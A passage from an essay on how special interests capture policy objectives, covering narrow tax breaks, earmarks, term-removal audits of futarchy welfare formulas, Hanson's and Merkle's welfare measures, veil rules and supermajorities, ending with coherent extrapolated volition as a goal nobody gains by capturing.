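A provision may have few beneficiaries for good reasons. In 2008, Congress used a bank rescue bill to exempt simple wooden arrows for children from a tax of about 40 cents per arrow. Critics mocked the exemption, which only a few manufacturers could use, but the tax could exceed the price of the arrow.

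A count of beneficiaries is also easy to get around. Suppose a tax break is worth £10 million to one company. If the drafters widen it to let 100 small firms save £10,000 each, the cost rises by only a tenth, to £11 million, but the tax break now has 101 beneficiaries. A better measure would use each beneficiary's share of the gain. Competition economists do this for markets by squaring each firm's market share and adding up the squares. One divided by that sum is the effective number of firms. The same calculation gives this tax break an effective number of about 1.2 beneficiaries.

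Since 2007, the rules of the House of Representatives have required each bill to come with a list of its limited tax benefits and the members who requested them, or a statement that there are none. A provision counts as a limited tax benefit if it has 10 or fewer beneficiaries and its conditions do not apply uniformly to everyone who might qualify. Transition relief counts only if it helps a single beneficiary.

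The rule is an improvement on 1986, when House members voted before seeing even a partial list of narrow tax breaks. But a member can object only if a bill has neither a list nor a statement that it contains none. Such a statement satisfies the rule even if it is wrong, and committee reports on tax bills routinely include one. It is unclear whether the rule has made narrow tax breaks rarer.

### Giving every district the same treatment

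The economists James Buchanan and Roger Congleton proposed a stricter rule in *Politics by Principle, Not Interest* (1998). Under their generality principle, a majority may choose any policy as long as the policy treats everyone alike.

In the five-district example, three districts could gain by passing only their own projects. The generality principle forbids this by requiring the legislature to approve all five projects or none. Approving all five would leave every district 5 worse off, so even the three representatives who would have traded votes now vote against the projects.

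Projects worth more than they cost still pass. If each project cost 8 in total instead of 15, every district would pay 8 and receive 10, and all five representatives would vote in favour. Courts don't have to decide which projects are worthwhile, because the representatives have no reason to support wasteful ones.

The result depends on the districts being alike. Suppose one district lies on a flood plain, and its project is a flood defence worth 20 to its residents. The other four projects are still worth 10 each, and every project costs 15. If all five pass, the district on the flood plain gains 5 and the others lose 5 each. The package therefore fails by four votes to one, and the country goes without a flood defence worth more than it would cost.

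The main objection to the principle is that equal treatment blocks justified priorities as well as favours. Buchanan and Congleton accept that it will sometimes prevent a good policy, but reply that a constitution has to be judged as a whole. A legislature that is free to make good exceptions will also make bad ones, and interest groups will spend money competing for them.

Whether a complete ban on overly specific terms is justified depends on how many of the exceptions it blocks would be worthwhile. If a wasteful project loses 5 and a worthwhile one gains 5, the ban does better than allowing exceptions only when fewer than half of the projects that would otherwise pass are worthwhile. If a worthwhile project gains 20, that threshold falls to a fifth. No one has measured these proportions, and they probably differ widely between roads, taxes and medicines.

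Legislators can often avoid the choice by stating the priority as a general rule. For example, they could offer a flood defence to any district where the expected damage exceeds the cost, even if only one qualifies today. Long describes how the Massachusetts legislature of the 1890s voted money to injured state workers and their families one case at a time, so a family's relief depended on its representative. Legislatures later passed general laws on pensions and disability benefits, which helped similar people whether or not they had influence.

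A general formula would count the same outcome equally wherever it occurs and whoever produces it. That would rule out the term for the road and North Carolina's extra credit for pig waste. It would allow the higher weight that NICE gives to severe conditions, because that weight applies to any disease that is severe enough. But it would not rule out every favour, since a bonus for each tonne of domestic steel treats all steelmakers alike and does nothing for other producers. Someone still has to decide whether the class should be steel, metals or all manufacturing, a question that has troubled the courts.

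### Does scandal deter legislators?

Hanson's second defence depends on the public noticing overly specific terms, and doesn't require judges. Earmarks provide the best evidence of how well this might work. An earmark directs public money to a particular project at a legislator's request, usually with a plain description of what the money is for.

The most famous one resembles Hanson's road. In 2005, Congress set aside $223 million for a bridge between Ketchikan, Alaska, and an island with the town's airport and about 50 residents. Critics called it the "Bridge to Nowhere", and it became a national joke. Within months, Congress removed the requirement to build the bridge, though it let Alaska keep the money. The state abandoned the project in 2007.

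That year, both houses of Congress began to require lists of earmarks that named the members who had requested them. The House also voted to remove $129,000 for a project in North Carolina that promoted Christmas trees. This was a rare success for Representative Jeff Flake, who had tried to remove dozens of other earmarks.

The lists do not seem to have embarrassed many members. Congress still approved more than 9,000 earmarks a year from fiscal year 2008 to 2010, and members often announced their own in press releases. The five-district example suggests that this is because a project benefits the representative's own voters, while the people who pay for it and receive nothing vote in other districts.

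Congress gave up earmarks in 2011. Some members then wrote to or telephoned agencies to ask for money for particular projects, which left less of a public record. Earmarks returned in 2021 with stricter rules, including online publication of requests and a ban on grants to for-profit companies. In fiscal year 2023, Congress funded more than 7,000 earmarks at a cost of about $15 billion.

Scandal therefore seems to work only occasionally, when a favour is absurd enough for people elsewhere to care about and short enough to repeat. For example, xAI removed an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump soon after users found it. A weight of 0.3 on "regional freight access" is neither absurd nor easy to repeat, even if it costs more than the bridge. Mitchell (2018) points out in a history of the American tax code that special interests sometimes lose to the general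 public, but the public would first have to learn what the weight does.

### Removing a term to see what changes

An auditor can test a term in a weighted sum by removing it, recalculating every decision, and seeing which decisions change and who loses. Machine-learning researchers use a similar method, called ablation, to find out which parts of a system matter.

Suppose a formula has three terms, and four proposals have the following effects on it. The legislature adopts any proposal with a positive total.

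| Proposal | Income | Health | Road term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the road | −2 | 0 | +3 | +1 |
| Limit air pollution | −1 | +3 | 0 | +2 |
| Expand hospitals | −2 | +4 | 0 | +2 |
| Enlarge a port | +4 | −1 | 0 | +3 |

With every term included, the pollution limit, the hospitals, the port and the road all pass. Without the health term, the pollution limit and the hospitals fail. Without the income term, only the port fails, and without the road term, only the road fails. Removing the income term or the road term changes one decision in each case, so the auditor can't identify the favour just by counting changed decisions. The auditor also has to look at who loses. If the port raises incomes across the country, many people lose when it fails, whereas the road's failure mainly hurts its builders and the owners of nearby land.

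The result could go to a court or directly to the public. "This term builds one road and makes the rest of us worse off by 2" is much easier to repeat than a coefficient. But the check doesn't show whether a narrow benefit is deserved, and the benefit from a term for a rare disease may be.

Legislators can also easily evade the check by replacing one term with two that reward the same project. Suppose they replace the road term with one for lorry traffic in coastal counties and one for access to ports, and the road earns 3 on each. Its total is now +4. If the auditor removes either term, the total falls to +1 and the road still passes, so neither term appears to matter. The road fails only if the auditor removes both.

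Testing every pair of terms would expose this trick, but it would miss three duplicates. A formula with 20 terms has 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and more than a million possible combinations, which a computer can test if the formula is simple. A computer could also calculate each term's Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages the term's effect over every order in which the terms could be added. With two duplicates, each would get half the credit for the road. It is quicker to group the terms by who gains from them and remove each group together, provided the auditor knows who gains.

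Under futarchy, the calculation would require more markets, because the ordinary prices reflect only what traders expect for the whole index. To test a single term, the exchange would have to open another pair of markets on an index without that term. Agencies would already be measuring every term, so they could settle the bets. But testing 20 terms would require 20 extra pairs for each proposal, and few people might trade in them. A company could test a ranking formula much more easily by running its software again, as long as the software uses separate terms.

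If the objective omits a harm, the auditor has no term to remove and would have to add a value for the harm. To test a changed weight, the auditor would restore the old one. If NICE returned to its old limit, for example, medicines that pass only under the new limit would fail. The decision on a medicine that passes under either limit would not change, even if its manufacturer had used the higher limit to raise its price. To detect such price increases, the auditor would have to compare prices as well as decisions.

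## Who chooses the objective, and how it may be changed

An auditor who finds a term in the objective that rewards building one particular road can only report it. Someone with power over the objective has to remove the term, and under futarchy that would be the legislature, which may have added it. The defence against capture therefore depends partly on who writes the objective and how easily they can change it later.

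Hanson's *Ways to Choose A Futarchy Welfare Measure* describes five methods. A legislature could keep editing the formula, the nation could use its own market value, statisticians could fit a formula to citizens' choices, every citizen could submit a formula, or every citizen could rate the past year. The paper does not address who decides which quantities the state measures. Lobbyists could try to influence that decision, because a formula can give weight only to something that somebody measures. For example, a lobbyist who wants a coastal road could start by getting lorry traffic in coastal counties into the official statistics.

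### A legislature or a market price

Hanson favours the legislature because people can judge a proposal more easily when it changes only one part of how government works. The legislature was also the most popular choice when he polled his readers, followed by market value and then the fitted formula.

Special interests need a majority to capture a legislature, and vote trading can supply one. People without a vote, such as foreigners and future generations, count only if voters care about them. But legislators argue in public and leave a record. Hanson imagines supporters of an amendment pointing to real or hypothetical decisions where the new formula would lead to a better choice than the old one, while opponents point to decisions where it would lead to a worse one. Opponents of the road term could show that it leads to choosing the road over a cheaper one that saves as much time, though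 they would still need the votes to defeat it.

To use market value, the nation would make citizenships tradeable and add their total price to the value of its land, buildings and other assets. Hanson compares such a nation to an apartment complex run to maximize rent after expenses.

Property owners would hardly need to manipulate this measure, because it already favours them. Suppose a town has 100 homes worth £300,000 each, or £30 million in total. If ten more homes lowered the price of every home to £270,000, the total would fall to £29.7 million even though ten more families had somewhere to live. A market that maximised the total would reject the new homes, even if they cost nothing to build. The price of citizenship has a similar flaw because it depends on what buyers can pay, so a poor citizen who loves the country affects it much less than a rich foreigner who might move there.

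Hanson also mentions a simpler measure that equals 1 if the nation survives in some sufficient form over a very long period and 0 if it doesn't. A steelmaker could not easily work a bonus for itself into this measure, but a miserable dictatorship that lasted would score 1, and traders would have to wait generations to be paid.

### Asking citizens

Under the third method, a computer would show random citizens pairs of randomly drawn packages of outcomes, ask which is better, and fit a formula to their answers. AI companies build reward models in much the same way. Suppose citizens split evenly between a plan that gives £300 a year and one that gives £100 a year plus a tenth of a year of life. The extra £200 would then balance a tenth of a year of life, so the formula would give a full year of life 2,000 times the weight of £1 a year.

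A lobby would find it expensive to bribe people before it knew whom the computer would pick, so it would do better to influence the questions. Whoever decides how the computer draws and describes the packages can affect millions of answers at once. For example, an air-quality figure in micrograms per cubic metre means little to most people, who may ignore it and choose the package with more money. Even though nobody had lied, the fitted formula would then put too little weight on clean air.

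The fourth method gives citizens more control and therefore more room for strategy. Each would submit a complete welfare function with values between 0 and 1, and the state would add the functions together. The limit stops anyone from submitting a million, but people can still use their whole range on one outcome. Suppose 1% of citizens submit a function that equals 1 if freight traffic on the coast exceeds a certain level and 0 otherwise, and only the road would push traffic above that level. The other 99% submit balanced functions, each of which falls by 0.001 if the state builds the road. Averaged over all citizens, the road adds 0.01 from the first group and subtracts about 0.001 from the second, so the state builds it. About 0.1% of citizens would be enough to get this result. Taking the median instead of the sum would prevent this, but it would also ignore small groups with a good case.

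Most people would not write a function themselves. Hanson expects organisations to offer help, and a union, party or company whose template became popular would gain great influence with only some publicity. He would also charge citizens for functions that need a lot of computation, which is reasonable but might discourage people from writing careful ones.

The fifth method comes from the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, who helped to invent public-key cryptography. Merkle (2016), in *DAOs, Democracy and Governance*, proposes asking every citizen once a year how good the year has been, from 0 for the worst possible to 1 for the best. The average is that year's collective welfare, A. The quantity that traders bet on, D, combines it with later years:

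D(this year) = 0.05 × A(this year) + 0.95 × D(next year)

This year has a weight of 5%, and each later year's weight is 5% smaller than the one before, so next year's is 4.75%. Merkle wanted to avoid elections because campaigns deceive voters, who have little reason to study policies, whereas people know how their own year went.

However, citizens may not rate their year honestly. Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Merkle's Futarchy* argues that a citizen's best strategy is almost surely to report either 0 or 1. Suppose 100,000 of a country's million citizens are miners who want a subsidy. They would honestly rate their year at 0.65 with the subsidy and 0.60 without it, and the subsidy would lower everyone else's rating by 0.01. The average would fall by 0.004, so traders would reject the subsidy. But if the miners announce that they will report 1 with the subsidy and 0 without it, and traders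 believe them, the subsidy raises the expected average by 0.091. The miners risk nothing by making this threat, since nobody can check how good their year was. Other groups could make threats too, and the ratings would then measure how well each group was organised.

An average also improves when unhappy people leave. If nine citizens report 0.7 and one reports 0.2, the average is 0.65, and driving out the unhappy one raises it to 0.7. Courts could forbid that, but it would still count as an improvement by this measure.

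GreaterWrong describes another possibility, in which citizens vote on a list of ready-made measures, such as GDP over the next four, eight or thirty years, or happiness in a large survey. Whoever draws up the list then holds the power. If 60% of voters want some version of GDP but split 25, 20 and 15 among the three periods, happiness wins with 40%. An opponent of GDP would therefore have good reason to propose a fourth version, to split its vote further.

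### Few terms or many

None of these methods determines how many quantities the formula should include. *Optimocracy*, a self-published proposal, includes only two, median income and healthy years of life. It would use historical data from thousands of jurisdictions to estimate which policies raise them, and publish a recommendation before every major vote. Politicians would still make the decisions, but the system would fund the campaigns of those who follow its advice.

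An objective with only two measures, income and health, is easy to monitor, because anyone who wanted to add a third for domestic steel would have to explain why steel belonged beside them. But the short list leaves out much, including liberty, wildlife and most of what happens to the poor. For example, if five households earn 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, a policy that takes 5 from each of the two poorest leaves median income at 30. Interest groups would also try to influence the statistical work. Researchers have to choose which places to compare and which other influences to allow for, and a group that could affect those choices could change the recommendation without changing either measure.

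Rethink Priorities points out that measures that are hard to falsify, such as GDP and life expectancy, miss much of what people value, while subtler ones are easier to manipulate. Its exaggerated example of the first problem is a law that makes everyone spend an hour a day handing out $100 bills to raise GDP. GDP excludes gifts, so the law would have to call each payment a fee for some trivial service. Its example of the second problem is a survey that asks people to rate how they feel about their lives from 1 to 10. A company could bribe the pollsters, or run a social media campaign that shifted people's idea of a normal answer from 5 to 7.

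Hanson also responds to the related worry that a formal measure would neglect whatever is hard to measure. Teachers paid by test scores may neglect everything else, partly because they dislike having their pay depend on a noisy measure of the rest. Speculators care much less about risk, and they don't produce the welfare they bet on. He concludes that the formula should include everything that contributes substantially to welfare, even if the available measures are poor.

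Hanson is right about random error. If a happiness survey is equally likely to come out 0.05 too high or 0.05 too low, whatever the government does, the errors cancel on average in both markets and the gap between their prices stays the same. His reply fails when a policy changes the error. Hanson considers this unlikely for deliberate corruption, because the culprit would have to commit to distorting the measurement if the decision went one way but not if it went the other. But ordinary business can create that commitment. A developer who builds a new resort will advertise how happy life is there, but has no reason to if the resort never opens. Traders would expect the advertising to raise the survey results, and would bid up the price in the market that assumes the resort is built.

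A long list of measures gives special interests other openings. Related measures can count the same benefit twice, as Rethink Priorities notes about GDP and poverty. A legislature that gives exports, factory output and industrial jobs a weight of 0.1 each may have given manufacturing a total of 0.3 without debating that number. Public attention is also limited, and opponents have ten times as many weights to check with twenty terms as with two, while a steelmaker has to study only the ones that affect steel.

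As a compromise, the legislature could set a weight for each broad aim, such as health or income, and let statisticians choose the measures within each. A lobby could then shift weight from one health measure to another, but couldn't increase the total for health without a public vote. The statisticians would gain power, so the compromise would work only if they were hard to influence.

Some protections, such as those for basic rights, are safer outside the formula. Hanson suggests giving rights violations a large negative weight, and adds that a constitution could also let courts reject policies that violate rights. Courts are the better protection against capture, because legislators can outweigh a penalty by raising the value of something else. If each violation subtracts 5 and legislators have made a road worth 30, a route that requires five violations still scores 5 before its other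 costs. A court's ban on that route would hold even if legislators raised the road's value to 300.

### Old bets and later vetoes

Hanson wants the formula to change rarely so that agencies have fewer versions to calculate. When the markets consider a bill, traders acquire assets that pay according to the formula then in force. Those assets stay in circulation, and agencies have to keep calculating that formula, until the state has measured all the future outcomes the assets depend on. Revising the formula every month would create 120 versions in ten years, compared with two if the legislature revised it every five years.

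When the formula is revised less often, lobbies have fewer chances to demand a term in it. But any term they have already won is also better protected, since a steel bonus that enters the formula just after a revision is safe for five years.

Britain's Retail Prices Index shows how existing financial contracts can delay the correction of a flawed measure. The index tends to overstate inflation, and it lost its status as an official "national statistic" in 2013. But payments on some government bonds are tied to it, and the holders would receive less if it were accurate. In 2020 the Treasury refused to allow the planned reform before 2030, when the last of a specially protected group of these bonds matures. The bondholders had a fair complaint because they had relied on the index, but taxpayers bear the cost of the delay. Hanson's plan is better in this respect because it would settle old bets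 by the old formula and make new decisions by the corrected one.

Mistakes might still do lasting damage before the legislature acted, so Hanson adds a veto. The markets would also estimate each policy's effect on welfare as the legislature will define it in, say, a year. A clearly negative estimate would veto the policy.

The road raises the index by 1 with its special term and lowers it by 2 without it. If q is the chance that legislators will remove the term within the year, the later index is expected to change by

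(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−2) = 1 − 3q

This is negative whenever q is more than a third, so if we ignore the margin, the veto can stop the road even when the term is more likely than not to survive.

The same device could help a lobby before it had changed the index. Suppose a pollution limit would add 2 to the present index, and traders see a 60% chance that industry's allies will soon add a term that penalises the limit by 4. The limit's expected effect on the later index is 2 − 2.4, or −0.4, so it fails because of a term that nobody has yet passed. Hanson concedes that the veto would give more power to representatives who know what changes are coming, but thinks this may be acceptable in return for catching errors.

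### Making authors wait

Another way to discourage favours is to make it hard for the people who write an objective to know whom they will help. The legal scholar Vermeule (2001), in *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*, calls a rule that does this a veil rule. It leaves people free to act selfishly but hides from them which decision would serve their interests.

Delaying a change can make lawmakers less certain that they will benefit from it. Under the Twenty-Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution, a change in the pay of members of Congress takes effect only after the next House election. A member who might lose that election can't be sure whether she or her successor will receive a pay rise. A legislature could similarly delay every amendment to its welfare formula until four years after the vote.

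Delay works well against politicians, who often lose their seats, but poorly against people whose interests hardly change. The owners of land beside the road will probably still own it in four years. A company that discounts the future at 8% a year would value a permanent favour of £10 million a year at £125 million if it started now and about £92 million if it started in four years, so it would still lobby. Vermeule also warns that veil rules make officials less active, because they are partly motivated by self-interest. Legislators who can't benefit from an amendment may not bother to correct a careless one.

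Making rules last longer might also create uncertainty, because nobody knows whom a permanent rule will favour in thirty years. Vermeule doubts that this restrains people much, because they care and know more about the near future and expect their successors to find ways around inconvenient rules.

Both devices can protect a captured term. If repeal also takes four years, and the steel bonus costs the public 8 a year, the delay alone costs 32. Vermeule mentions a much worse example in a footnote. The original US Constitution barred Congress from prohibiting the import of slaves before 1808, and barred any amendment of that clause until then. The drafters all knew who would gain, and the restriction on change protected the trade for about two decades.

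### Expiry dates and supermajorities

A term with an expiry date lapses unless the legislature renews it. This makes it easier to end a favour that has lost its supporters, because opponents need only wait, but it helps less when the beneficiaries remain organised. Congress created a tax credit for business research in 1981 to last until 1985, renewed it many times, and made it permanent in 2015. The credit may well be good policy, but its history shows that an expiry date doesn't prevent a measure from becoming permanent. Each renewal also gives legislators another chance to ask the beneficiaries for contributions.

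The greater danger is that good terms expire too. Steelmakers will defend a steel bonus when it comes up for renewal, but perhaps nobody will defend a term for clean air. Polluters could then get rid of that term by obstructing its renewal instead of having to repeal it, and the formula would no longer count the harm they cause.

A supermajority rule works better against vote trading. Suppose n of N districts must agree, and each project gives its own district B and costs C in total, shared equally. If the coalition includes only its own projects, each member pays nC/N, so the package is attractive only if

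B > nC/N

In the five-district example, where B is 10 and C is 15, requiring four votes would make each member pay 12 for a benefit of 10, so the package would fail. Less wasteful projects could still pass, because four members would gain from any package whose projects each cost less than 12.5 in total. Only unanimity would rule out every project that costs more than 10.

But suppose the three projects are already in the formula, and one of their supporters loses an election to a critic. Three of the five representatives now favour repeal. That is enough under simple majority rule, but under the four-vote rule the two remaining supporters can block repeal indefinitely.

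Special interests would find it harder to win and keep tax breaks if these were hard to create and easy to repeal. Legislatures sometimes do the opposite. In California, a simple majority can create most tax breaks, but repealing one generally takes two-thirds, because the state constitution treats the repeal as a tax increase. But making terms easy to remove from a welfare formula could help special interests, because removing a term can itself be a favour. If a simple majority could delete the value of clean air and restoring it took four votes in five, polluters would have an easier task than their opponents.

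So no rule about how quickly or easily terms can be changed is neutral between good and bad ones. Rules that make change slow or difficult make most sense when the starting formula is sound and lobbies are likely to make it worse. A new or badly flawed formula needs to be easy to revise. Similarly, Rethink Priorities argues that a society that votes to protect certain species may build policies and identities around them, and then hesitate to change its priorities when it learns that other species suffer more. It adds that an explicit process for changing goals could also improve on the present, when goals are often unstated.

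### Defining, measuring and optimising

Even a perfect formula can fail if the people who benefit from its results also control the figures used to calculate it. Futarchy therefore separates the tasks of defining, measuring and optimising welfare, and Hanson would forbid the markets to approve any policy that substantially changes how agencies measure it. Otherwise, the markets would approve a new survey question that merely made people sound happier. He would split the approval of treaties for the same reason. If two nations agreed to count each other's welfare, the markets could judge the trade provisions, but the legislature would have to approve the weight given to the other nation's welfare.

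Merkle would let the markets change almost everything, including the measure itself. He argues that a ban on modifying the measure is hard to justify if traders expect the new version to do better by the standard of the original. This is a fair defence of changes to the formula, because traders betting on the original score would gain nothing from a change that only inflated the new one. But it doesn't cover changes in how the agency collects the original score. Merkle accepts that the survey's instructions and the publicity around it would greatly affect people's answers, and Overcoming Bias warns that such changes could become self-supporting.

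To protect the figures from corruption, Hanson suggests that several agencies measure the same thing and that the state use the median. If there are three agencies and the honest ones report similar figures, bribing one barely moves the median, but bribing two is enough to control it. The protection depends on the agencies being independent of each other. Three agencies whose directors all owe their jobs to the same president offer little more protection than one.

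A recent American case shows how easily a director can be dismissed. On 1 August 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and cut its figures for May and June by a combined 258,000. Hours later, President Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and claimed without evidence that the figures were rigged. Her predecessor, whom Trump had appointed, called the dismissal groundless. Large revisions can justify reviewing a survey's methods, but they are not evidence of fraud, because the bureau routinely revises early estimates as more employers reply.

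The dismissal doesn't show that anyone altered a later figure. Under futarchy it could still do harm, because traders bet on what the agency will publish. If they expected the next director to publish figures that favored the president's policies, they would bid up the prices of those policies, which would then pass before anyone had falsified anything. A fixed term for the director would help only if the president couldn't end it early. Having a body that gains nothing from the figures appoint the director would also help. The World Bank stood to gain from its country rankings, because it was asking the countries it ranked for capital.

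Separation also has to cover changes that are partly measurement and partly a choice of values, such as NICE's new scale for quality of life. A sensible rule would be to recalculate past decisions under the new method, as NICE did, and send the change to the elected body if many of those decisions would have been different. The elected body could still give in to pressure. Ministers had democratic authority to set NICE's price limit when they took control of it, but drug companies now know to lobby them about it.

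### Goals that nobody has a reason to fight over

One could try to reduce what a group would gain by capturing the objective, rather than make it harder to capture. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) took this approach to the initial goals of a very powerful AI. One of his aims was to give people no motive to fight over those goals. If the first people to build such a system could write in their own values, every group would have reason to build it first or to sabotage its rivals.

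He proposed that the AI should work out what humanity would want under better conditions. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes this as roughly what existing people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as it could, and understood and controlled themselves better. The AI would act only to the extent that most people's wishes under those conditions agreed. In principle, the result would be the same whoever built the system, so nobody would gain by being the builder.

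Coherent extrapolated volition is more ambitious than a veil rule, which temporarily hides who will win, but it is far from practical. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky considered his text on the idea obsolete almost immediately, and the main problems include the great difficulty of writing such a program and the possibility that human values would not converge.

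The procedure probably wouldn't end the fighting either. People would still disagree about whether to include animals or future generations, and about how the AI should imagine a wiser version of someone. A religious group might see the procedure as a threat rather than a neutral rule if it expected more knowledge to weaken its members' faith. Even a group that accepted the procedure might want to build the system itself because it didn't trust its rivals to follow the procedure.
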